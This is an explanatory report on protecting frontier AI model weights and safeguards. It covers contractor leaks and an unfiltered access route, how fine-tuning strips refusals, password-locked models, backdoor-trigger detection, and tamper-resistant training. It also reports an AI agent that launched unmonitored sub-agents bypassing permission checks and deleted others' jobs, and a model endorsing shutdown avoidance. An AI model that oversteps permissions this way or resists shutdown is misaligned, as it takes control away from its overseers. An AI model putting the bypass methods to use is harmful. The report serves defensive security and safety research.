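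*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed where to find the model, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Bloomberg's source backed up the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. The source said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

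Anthropic later disclosed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without its bioweapon filters (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). This may be the incident Bloomberg described, since both accounts involve contractors, a vendor's systems and the same model in the same month.

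Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had taken weights or customer data. The response time is weak evidence of its ability to detect such a theft, because the contractors had already had access for weeks and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. That is a fair criticism of restricting a model to a list of companies. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in, but a forum group getting in with a contractor's help is weak evidence that a government has done the same.

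A thief may also be able to use someone else's access without a key, by hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads. This would be especially useful if the agent's owner were exempt from the provider's filters. Anthropic considers serious help with biological weapons by this route extremely unlikely, partly for an economic reason explained in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If hijacking agents worked reliably, criminals would already be doing it on a large scale to get free computing, and nobody has seen a significant operation of that kind. This is better evidence against a large trade in hijacked agents than against a single careful attack.

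### Eleven months without filters

From May 2025 until April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off Anthropic's biological filters for everyone who used the contractors' platforms to test its models and give feedback. It also stopped the servers from recording which exchanges the filters would have flagged. About 50,000 people had this access, and they had around 133 million exchanges with the models. Every request still passed through Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could have blocked any of them, but nothing there was checking for biological weapons.

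Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the stored conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high-risk.

| Source of the flagged conversations | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Contractors testing the model with deliberate attacks | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Other contractors | 62 | All |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few of the conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. The middle row is the weak point. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic acknowledges that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, most usefully as a tester paid to ask dangerous questions. If one such person had written five of the 378 conversations, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three.

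The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that someone who claims to have got past a provider's classifiers may have found a route where the classifiers weren't running, rather than a clever prompt. Improving the classifiers wouldn't close that route.

### Misuse of a service and theft of the weights

All these people were using a model on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could stop them once it knew what they were doing. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes six months in which the company identified and disrupted cyber operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and political activists.

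A provider cannot cut off someone who has stolen the weights, because the thief no longer needs its servers. The US research organisation RAND (2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Meta had chosen to share LLaMA's weights, so that leak is weak evidence about how well a provider can guard weights it never shares.

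Better protection of the API may make theft more attractive. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to get a model's abilities in other ways. Lohn (2026) testified to a US commission on relations with China that China previously had limited reasons to steal American models, but that Mythos offered an advantage in cybersecurity and China could not try it out as a customer.

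A developer can reduce misuse by not releasing a model, but that does not protect the weights from theft. Anthropic's August report revealed an internal system, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and had no customers. A thief might want its weights more than those of any commercially available model.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's report sorts attacks into five categories by the people, time and money behind them. Each category has a matching security level, so a company at level 3 should be able to stop most attacks in the first three categories.

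| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Comparable effort | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals for several months | Up to $1 million |
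| SL4 | Leading states' routine operations | 100 specialists for a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states' top priorities | 1,000 specialists for years | Up to $1 billion |

The levels are points on a continuous scale. RAND based its judgements partly on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at leading AI companies, and some of the experts disagreed sharply. RAND averaged their opinions to estimate which attackers could carry out each kind of attack. The levels are therefore a useful common vocabulary, but a company that follows every recommendation for a level has not shown by experiment that it would stop the attackers that level is meant to stop.

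RAND concentrates on the weights because they are more valuable and easier to guard than the rest of a model. An engineer can remember an architecture, but the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and few people need to read the whole file. However, the company cannot disconnect the machines that hold the weights, because customers expect an answer at any hour.

Anthropic's own standard, ASL-3, took effect with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) separates the standard's two aims, preventing harmful use of the model and preventing theft of the weights. The part about theft covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and state programmes that use broad, untargeted attacks. It excludes sophisticated insiders and states that develop new methods for a particular target. This scope is closest to RAND's third level,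 although the two standards group attackers differently.

Anthropic recommends much more than this for the industry. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its policy calls for RAND's SL4 and protection against insiders, including the chief executive. In August 2026, however, Anthropic said that neither it nor any other leading developer could yet reliably stop the most capable states. Its admission about itself is stronger evidence than its claim about OpenAI and Google, because they are competitors whose defences it cannot inspect, and a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness.

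### Insiders and hosting partners

The custody assumption concerns outsiders, but who counts as an outsider is unclear. Claude runs on computers owned by cloud companies, including Google and Amazon, which also build competing models. Some of these companies' engineers maintain the machines that process Claude's weights, though they may never have permission to read the weights.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that this puts Anthropic in breach of its own policy. The policy promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams, and the essay counts possible teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon among them. Whether the essay is right depends partly on definitions, because a cloud company's engineer with access to the machines could also count as a sophisticated insider, whom the policy leaves out. That classification affects whether Anthropic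 has kept its promise, but the engineer could do the same damage in either case.

Storing weights with more hosts also gives attackers more places to steal them from. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as it adds computing power from companies whose security varies. Using several clouds gives a provider more capacity and makes it less dependent on any one of them, but an attacker can steal the weights by breaching only the least secure site that stores them.

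Software can also be an insider. ai.rud.is describes an Anthropic employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and the company's monitoring covered none of them. Anthropic found out when one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs. The company thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check. Nothing suggests that these agents copied any weights, but they had broad, unmonitored access on a sensitive system, which a company trying to protect its weights would want to prevent in a human employee.

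### What identity checks can achieve

After the first distillation campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types that people most often faked. Proxy networks now need more convincing false identities, which should make each replacement account more expensive. But students, independent researchers and new companies often have the least paperwork to prove who they are, so stricter checks are probably harder for honest applicants in these groups than for a large business.

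An identity check at sign-up also establishes only who opened the account. It cannot prevent a verified customer from reselling access, sharing a password or losing an API key. A provider could repeat the check more often, but when a business program sends requests all night, nobody is there to verify their identity.

Monitoring can catch some of what identity checks miss. Anthropic has seen attackers take over a customer's account or key and use Claude against that customer's systems, data or employees. It caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time. Such attacks are a better argument for keeping records than the general need to study misuse, because the customer whose data Anthropic keeps is also the one it protects. Keeping records is still a drawback for hospitals, banks and others that chose a service because it kept none of their data.

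### Limits on outgoing data

In a report, Anthropic lists ten controls on its model weights. These include requiring two people to approve access to the weights, hardware security keys for staff, and hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts. The public version of the report removes the caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell how completely Anthropic applies them.

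One of the ten measures limits how fast data can leave the servers. It suits language models because their answers are tiny compared with their weights. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy one terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes. At one megabit per second, the copy would take about 93 days, which gives the company much longer to detect the theft. A server that produces 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs only about a third of a megabit per second to send its text, so customers would not notice the limit.

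The advantage shrinks when many servers share a connection. A thousand such servers would send a terabyte of ordinary text in about seven hours, so a limit on their combined traffic would have to allow that much. The company therefore has to set limits close to each machine or inspect the outgoing data. Services that produce images or video also need higher limits.

The company also has to move weights, for example when it releases a model on another cloud. Each transfer needs an exception to the limit, and an attacker who can approve exceptions can use one to steal the weights. Requiring two people to approve each transfer makes theft harder, but it slows down engineers who have to repair a service at night.

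Limits on network traffic do not stop someone from physically removing a disk that holds the weights. Encryption helps, and RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit between machines. But an ordinary server has to decrypt the weights in memory to run the model, and an insider who controls that server may be able to read them there.

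## Why server-side controls fail once a user holds the weights

Someone who copies a model's weights from a server, or downloads weights that a developer has published, has direct access to the model. The provider's filters, hidden instructions and logs do not come with the weights, so the new holder can run the model without having to defeat these controls.

### The argument

The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

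1. Every server-side control is either code that runs around the weights or input that the model receives.
2. Whoever holds the weights in a usable form chooses which code runs and what input the model receives.
3. A server-side control therefore binds that person only if they agree to use it.

The first premise follows from how a model works. An answer depends on the weights, the input, and the code that turns logits into text and delivers it, so a provider that leaves the weights unchanged can act only on the input and the code. The second premise is nearly true by the definition of direct access. It fails if the holder has the file but can't freely run or change the model. Some developers hope to achieve this with defences built into the weights or with sealed hardware.

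Server-side controls fail against anyone who holds the weights, regardless of skill. Participants in Anthropic's first test spent thousands of hours attacking its classifiers, but with the weights, any of them could have run the model without the classifiers.

| Control on the server | Kind | On the holder's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Code | There is no account to check |
| Input and output filters | Code | They run only if the holder installs them |
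| Probe that reads activations | Code | The same, and the holder can read the activations too |
| System prompt or control token | Input | The holder writes the input |
| Hiding of logits and reasoning | Code | The holder can read both |
| Rate limit | Code | Only the hardware limits the speed |
| Log | Code | The provider receives no record |
| Withdrawal of access | Code | The provider cannot reach the copy |

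Some holders want these controls. A hospital that runs a downloaded model may install a filter to protect its patients, and a company that hosts the model for paying customers can apply every control in the table to those customers. However, monitoring, classifiers and bans "cannot be universally applied" once weights are public, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models for dangerous abilities, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). A developer might persuade most holders to keep a filter, but people planning harm have the least reason to agree.

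Server-side controls keep working on the original server. If someone stole Claude's weights, Anthropic's classifiers would still check every request to its API, but they wouldn't check prompts the thief ran on their own hardware.

### Refusals that come with the file

The argument does not cover refusals a model learned in training. These are part of the weights, so they work on anyone's computer. If nobody could remove them, a stolen or downloaded model would be much less useful for harm.

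A little further training usually weakens a model's safety training. In Qi and colleagues' tests, training Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 0.3% to 50%. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites three more papers from 2023 that undid safety training with little data, one of them on a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights.

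The finding that retraining can remove a model's refusals at low cost is empirical. No proof rules out a model whose refusals survive every affordable attempt at retraining. But getting a capable model without refusals never has to cost more than training a new one, because a holder can always train over the weights until nothing of the original is left. For the models in these studies, the actual cost was a tiny fraction of that maximum.

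Part of the reason is that a model's present behaviour says little about how fast training can change it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, work this out for a single training step. Let $S$ be the model's score on a forbidden ability, $g$ the gradient of the attacker's training objective and $\eta$ the size of the step. The score changes by roughly

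$$\Delta S \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla S, g \rangle$$

where $\nabla S$ is the direction in weight space that raises the score fastest. The bracket measures how far the training step points that way. $S$ itself does not appear on the right-hand side. Two models can both score near zero today, one on flat ground and the other at the foot of a steep slope, and the second will learn the ability much faster.

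The team then applied four methods that suppress knowledge of certain facts about 20 authors to a small Qwen model that had never seen those facts. It next trained each of the four resulting versions on other facts about the same authors. All four learned a substantial amount. On a measure of how much of the new training text a model can reproduce, one version rose from 0.112 to 0.326 and another from 0.032 to 0.257. The experiment concerns facts rather than refusals, but it clearly illustrates how a model that looks safe at release can change quickly afterwards.

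*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) describes a dilemma for developers. They want a model that responds readily to training and instructions so that they can make it stop or refuse, but an attacker with the weights can exploit the same responsiveness to undo the refusals. In tests on 76 scenarios, a Qwen model with 30 billion weights endorsed behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or copying itself in about 82% of its responses when given one short instruction. An opposite instruction reduced this to about 3%. These tests changed only the prompt, so they don't measure how easily retraining removes a refusal. Hoscilowicz concludes more broadly that keeping the weights on a server is the only widely deployed answer to the dilemma, and that even this does not stop attacks through prompts.

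### What removing refusals costs on recent models

An attacker interested in hacking would have had almost no safeguards to remove from some leading open models of 2026. AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and reported that safeguards hardly hindered its testing. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task but complied after a few more attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 also attempted the offensive tasks it was given.

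The evidence on biology is more mixed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the same model blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models, which implies that it blocked some. The two organisations used different questions, so both results can be right. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models. That would help a company whose customers can only send prompts to its copy, but it doesn't show whether the model's safeguards would survive retraining by someone who holds the weights.

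When a model does refuse requests, the cost of removing its refusals depends partly on its size. Training usually takes more memory than running the model, because the computer has to store gradients as well as weights. Amazon's Ergo, one of the largest recent open models, is about sixteen times the size of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model, so removing refusals from Ergo could cost considerably more. Methods such as LoRA reduce the cost.

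### Hardware, licences and laws

Running a very large model at all takes expensive equipment, and this keeps many people from using the weights even when they have them. The memory needed for $N$ weights stored at $b$ bits each is

$$N \times \frac{b}{8} \text{ bytes}$$

so a trillion weights take up a terabyte at 8 bits and half a terabyte at 4 bits. The table applies this to two real models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, lists Ergo at 1.1 trillion weights, and Forkast (2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion.

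| Model | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Chips with 80 GB each, at 8 and 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion weights | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | 13 and 7 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1,100 GB | 550 GB | 14 and 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | 35 and 18 |

These figures cover only the weights. The key-value cache also needs memory, and its size grows with the length of the conversation. Even so, the eight 80 GB chips on which Si and colleagues trained their magic-token model would hold a trillion weights at 4 bits and leave 140 GB free. The model still runs with its weights rounded that far, though its answers can be somewhat worse.

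Solaiman and colleagues estimate that eight top-end chips cost about $200,000. That is too much for most individuals, but well within the $1 million budget that RAND assumes for one operation by a criminal syndicate. Holders can also rent chips by the hour. The cost of hardware therefore limits who can use the weights, but it doesn't restore any of the provider's controls over those who can pay. That cost also falls as chips improve and smaller models become more capable.

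Licences and laws still apply to downloaded models. Moonshot chose a modified MIT licence for Kimi K3, and a developer can sue a company that breaks its licence terms. A business with customers and assets has good reason to comply. Criminal law also applies to someone who breaks into a computer, whichever model they used.

But these measures work by threatening consequences afterwards, and someone has to find the offender first. On a hosted service, the provider's log may contain the evidence, and a ban on an API account takes effect at the next request, without a court. If the model runs on a private machine, any record is on the offender's own disk. New laws have a similar limit. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. A ban could have stopped future releases, but it would not have erased the copies people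 already had.

### Hidden abilities without the password

Si and colleagues designed their magic tokens to stay hidden from API users, and did not claim to hide them from people with the weights. Someone with the weights can put any token in the system prompt, but still has to know which one. If one chip could test 1,000 strings a second, trying all 2.8 trillion would take about 90 years, or about a month on a thousand chips. The holder can avoid this search by retraining the model to try to bring out the hidden behaviour without a token.

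Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether a developer could use this approach to uncover an ability that a model has but doesn't show. They used "password-locked" models with about 7 billion weights each, trained to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The team then tried to recover the good answers by fine-tuning the models without using the password.

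The experiments covered four main tasks: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. On the first three, which call for long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information and is easier to memorise. Explanations of code improved quickly but never became as good as they were with the password.

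The team also locked some models with a different password for each subject. Fine-tuning on one locked subject usually unlocked the others, though less reliably for multiple-choice questions. Examples from a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the rest. A provider therefore can't count on separate passwords to keep one mode locked when someone unlocks another. These locks were weaker from the start, however, so the test may overstate the problem.

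A user who holds the weights may have no good examples to train on, especially for tasks they can't do themselves. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from a weaker model, the locked models improved beyond the weaker model but often stayed far below their performance with the password. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to tell good answers from bad ones, and it recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It worked poorly in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it almost never found a correct solution to learn from. Javaheri and colleagues' student models had the same difficulty with problems they never solved.

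Fine-tuning may produce shallow locks that are unusually easy to undo. In a test of this, tiny models with 18 million weights that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock, but the total was still small.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a naturally hidden ability may be harder to bring out than one a developer deliberately trained. This matters less for magic tokens, because Si and colleagues deliberately trained the unfiltered mode. They did not test whether fine-tuning would unlock that mode without the token, but these results make it likely. They were therefore sensible to keep that version private, which protects it better than the token would.

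### Finding the trigger in the weights

Someone who holds the weights can also search for the token. Most research on such searches is about backdoors planted by attackers, but the same methods could reveal a provider's token.

Bullwinkel and colleagues built their scanner around the leaked training examples they had found in backdoored models. It collects text the model has memorised, picks out recurring fragments, and ranks them by their effect on the model. A real trigger tends to make the next words more predictable and the answer unlike the model's usual one. The model also processes the trigger's tokens largely apart from the rest of the prompt. The scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger or what it does.

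The scanner was tested on 41 models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights, that had been trained to write a fixed sentence. In 36 of them, it found a string that triggered the sentence. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Someone who holds the weights and is looking for a provider's token has little reason to worry about false alarms, because testing a wrong candidate takes only a moment.

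The scanner also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. In one of these, the string it found did not resemble the original. The scanner often did not need to recover the exact trigger in the easier task either. For Llama 3.1 8B, the reconstructed triggers had an average similarity of only 0.65 to the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method that never runs the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw measurements are nearly useless, because two harmless fine-tuned versions of the same model produce similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore computes

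$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

where $\sigma(k)$ is the measurement for token $k$, and $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are its mean and standard deviation across pairs of harmless versions. A high value means that this particular round of training had an unusual effect on that token.

In all 14 cases tested on ordinary backdoors in two small models, the method's highest-ranked token was part of the trigger. Si and colleagues' model would meet one condition for this method, since anyone can download its base model, Qwen3-8B. But the method discards candidates that contain digits or have fewer than three letters. A random string of letters and digits would probably split into such pieces, so the method as designed might well miss a magic token.

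A provider could also hide the token deliberately. The same paper tested a training penalty that reduced the trace the method detects. The method then failed on both trigger designs at every penalty strength tested, while the backdoor worked as well as before. But in all eight models trained with the penalty, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined, although not in the combined ranking.

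Other methods find only the general theme of a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* examined a model that dropped its safeguards when a request was placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method found the idea of playing an old-fashioned character, but none of the prompts it produced set off the behaviour. A clue about meaning would help even less if the trigger were a random string.

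Theory doesn't settle whether a magic token can stay hidden. Cryptographers have proved that someone who constructs the weights of certain networks directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection will detect. Some of these proofs cover only simple networks, and some rest on unproved assumptions about hard problems. Magic tokens, however, are backdoors that a model learns from examples, and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* also cites an argument by Kaneko that backdoors of this kind can be detected. If ordinary training can teach the model to recognise a trigger, an inspector with the weights should be able to learn it too.

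Even if the token that triggers the behaviour were perfectly hidden, a user who holds the weights could bring out the behaviour by fine-tuning, or remove the ordinary refusals from any other copy of the model.

### How far behind downloadable models are

A provider can keep its weights secure and its filters running, and still prevent little harm if people can download a comparable model. Suppose $B$ is the set of tasks that a hosted model could do but the provider blocks, and $O$ the set that the same person could do with an open model. The provider's controls make a difference only for the tasks in

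$$B \setminus O$$

which means those in $B$ but not in $O$. As open models improve, $O$ grows and this difference shrinks, unless the hosted models improve as well.

Raschka measured the time gap between open and closed models. For each open model, he looked for the first day when a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score on an index that makes models from different years comparable.

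| Open model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On December 3, 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grew to 93 only because another 29 days passed. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so open models could be further behind the companies' best internal work.

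In June, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 worldwide after Amazon researchers reported a way past its safeguards. Less than six months later, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, whose overall score of 323 matched the one Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. No government order can switch off every copy of those weights. The score measures general ability, so Ergo may not be as good as Fable 5 at finding software flaws.

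Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged by an average of four months on its own index since January 2026. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. Developers can prepare for public tests, even unintentionally, so the longer lag may better reflect how the models perform on unfamiliar work.

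A lag in months also says little about how much more the leading models can do. Mozilla analysed data on the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete half the time. It estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind and that the length doubled every 5.5 months for closed ones. That gives closed models an advantage of

$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If closed models doubled every three months instead, the same lag would mean tasks about 2.8 times as long. Mozilla also found that open models were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. At those two rates they would catch up in about 11 months, but the lags in Raschka's table show no such steady decline.

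On hacking, the subject that worries governments most, AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind the leading closed models on 70 short tasks and almost seven months behind on longer simulated attacks. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on an Epoch AI index. AISI had warned that open models might not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Barry's figure is consistent with that warning, although it comes from a different test.

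### The dispute over added risk

People disagree about how much danger an open model adds to what attackers can already do. Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the model with, since it may look dangerous compared with a search engine but ordinary compared with models that anyone could already download.

In the assessment by the British and American institutes, published four days before Moonshot was due to release Kimi K3's weights, the model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. In another test, the leading models gained full control of a program in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. On these figures, keeping the strongest models' weights private still denied attackers substantial capability in July 2026, and releasing Kimi K3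 gave them only modestly more than GLM-5.2 already had.

But Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Still, a free model had done what only four publicly released closed models had done in the institutes' earlier tests. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route to the end, so success there does not mean that the model could break into a well-protected company.

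The comparison with American models is also biased toward the view that Kimi K3 adds little, because UK AISI and CAISI tested those models with their outer safeguards off, whereas the public gets them with the safeguards on. For an attacker who can't get past the filters, a model that reaches step 17 may be more useful than one that could reach step 28 but is blocked from starting. AISI also found open models cheaper. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

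In October, a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a more realistic example. GLM-5.3 used public security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. This is strong evidence that an open model can do damaging work. Measuring the added risk would also require knowing whether an older open model, or a skilled person using a hosted one, could have done the same. Mozilla could also reduce the danger by delivering fixes sooner.

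Mozilla is a prominent supporter of open models. Its report mentions a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who use phones offline to diagnose disease in cassava. AISI also recognises benefits of open models, including privacy, stable versions and safety research that needs access to the weights, but it is concerned that a release is permanent.

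AISI regards the lag mainly as time to prepare. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Four to seven months is useful to a company that can update its software in a week, but may be too short for a hospital with old, hard-to-replace equipment.

Comparing each release only with the one before it can also hide a large total increase in what attackers can do. Going from step 11 to step 17 of a simulated attack may seem a small gain, but two more gains of that size would take an open model past the 28.5 steps that the best closed models averaged in July. To measure the combined effect of open releases, a developer would need to compare the newest model with what attackers could do before any of those releases came out.

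## Safeguards for models that run outside the provider's servers

People who hold a model's weights can run it without the provider's filters, so any protection has to work without the provider's servers. Developers have tried building protection into the weights, in the hope that removing it will take an attacker too much effort. They have also tried sending encrypted weights to hardware that runs the model without letting the hardware's owner read them.

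### Training against a future attacker

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to withhold abilities it still has. *Deep Ignorance*, a post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, argues that this can plausibly work only if users reach the model through an interface the developer monitors.

Tamper-resistant training tries to make the safeguards last after release. The developer repeatedly simulates an attack on a copy of the model, then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. In simplified form, training minimises

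$$\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[H(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda L(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $A(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack $A$, $H$ for the harmful ability that the attacked model shows, and $L$ for the original model's errors on ordinary tasks. The number $\lambda$ sets how much usefulness matters. The average covers only attacks that the developer thought of, and these have to be short because training includes so many of them. A real attacker can train for longer and with different settings.

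This may be why the published claims about these defences have held up badly. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) cites a review which found that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other teams attacked the defences, the best lasted several hundred steps.

Hossain and colleagues then tested 21 downloadable models against nine kinds of attack, trying 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. For these, the team used the weights that the defences' inventors had published, so a faulty copy of the method can't explain the results. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because an attacked model might agree to every request but be too damaged to give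 useful answers.

Each answer to a harmful request got a score from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly it complied. For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the average score above 0.74, which is good evidence that the attacks overcame the models' refusals. The scores don't measure whether the answers were correct, so the practical danger remains unclear.

Unlearning methods try to erase knowledge from a finished model, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that they have tended to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid some of the best methods.

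### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, the paper behind EleutherAI's post, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning dangerous biology by filtering their training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main collection. A gentler version used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones during the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

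The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The models resisted this substantially, lasting more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues did not include TAR, a well-known method that trains against simulated attacks, because it was expensive and delicate. Two earlier groups had found that it provided limited resistance to fine-tuning and made models less fluent.

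Ten thousand steps is a large attack by the standards of this research, but a cheap one. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the whole attack needs about

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. One Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed would finish in about nine hours. An attacker would probably run short of suitable text first, since 300 million tokens would fill a few thousand books.

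The models were also weak. The team tested them with harmless multiple-choice questions that served as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and stopped training the unfiltered model when it scored about 50%, compared with 25% for guessing. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the rest of biology, but this experiment could not test that.

A model can also use facts from its prompt that it never learned in training. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool would, the filtered models used it. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on chosen topics, helped against this, but none of the defences tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with retrieved documents.

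Filtering could still make such an attacker's work harder. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that human experts search their own field's literature better than outsiders do, and models may likewise search better in fields they know. At the time of the paper, nobody had directly tested this in large models.

### Sealing a model against later learning

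A filtered model lacks the forbidden knowledge but can still learn it through further training. Li and colleagues showed that a model's current low score is a poor guide to how quickly training can raise it, and they tried to make that learning harder. They fine-tuned a throwaway copy of the model on a sample of forbidden material and recorded which internal units became more active. They then trained the original model so that those units receive strongly negative inputs when it processes such material.

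This works because of the shape of the function each unit applies. When the input is far below zero, the function is almost flat, so a small change in the input barely changes the output. The gradient that would teach the unit something new is then tiny. The added training penalty is the average of

$$\max(0,\; u - \tau)^2$$

where $u$ is a unit's input and $\tau$ is a negative threshold. The penalty disappears once the input falls below the threshold.

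Li and colleagues tested this on hazardous knowledge that a model already had and on facts about authors that were new to other models. In the table, lower scores mean better protection.

| Test, after the attacker's fine-tuning | No defence | Best earlier method | Gradient sealing |
|---|---|---|---|
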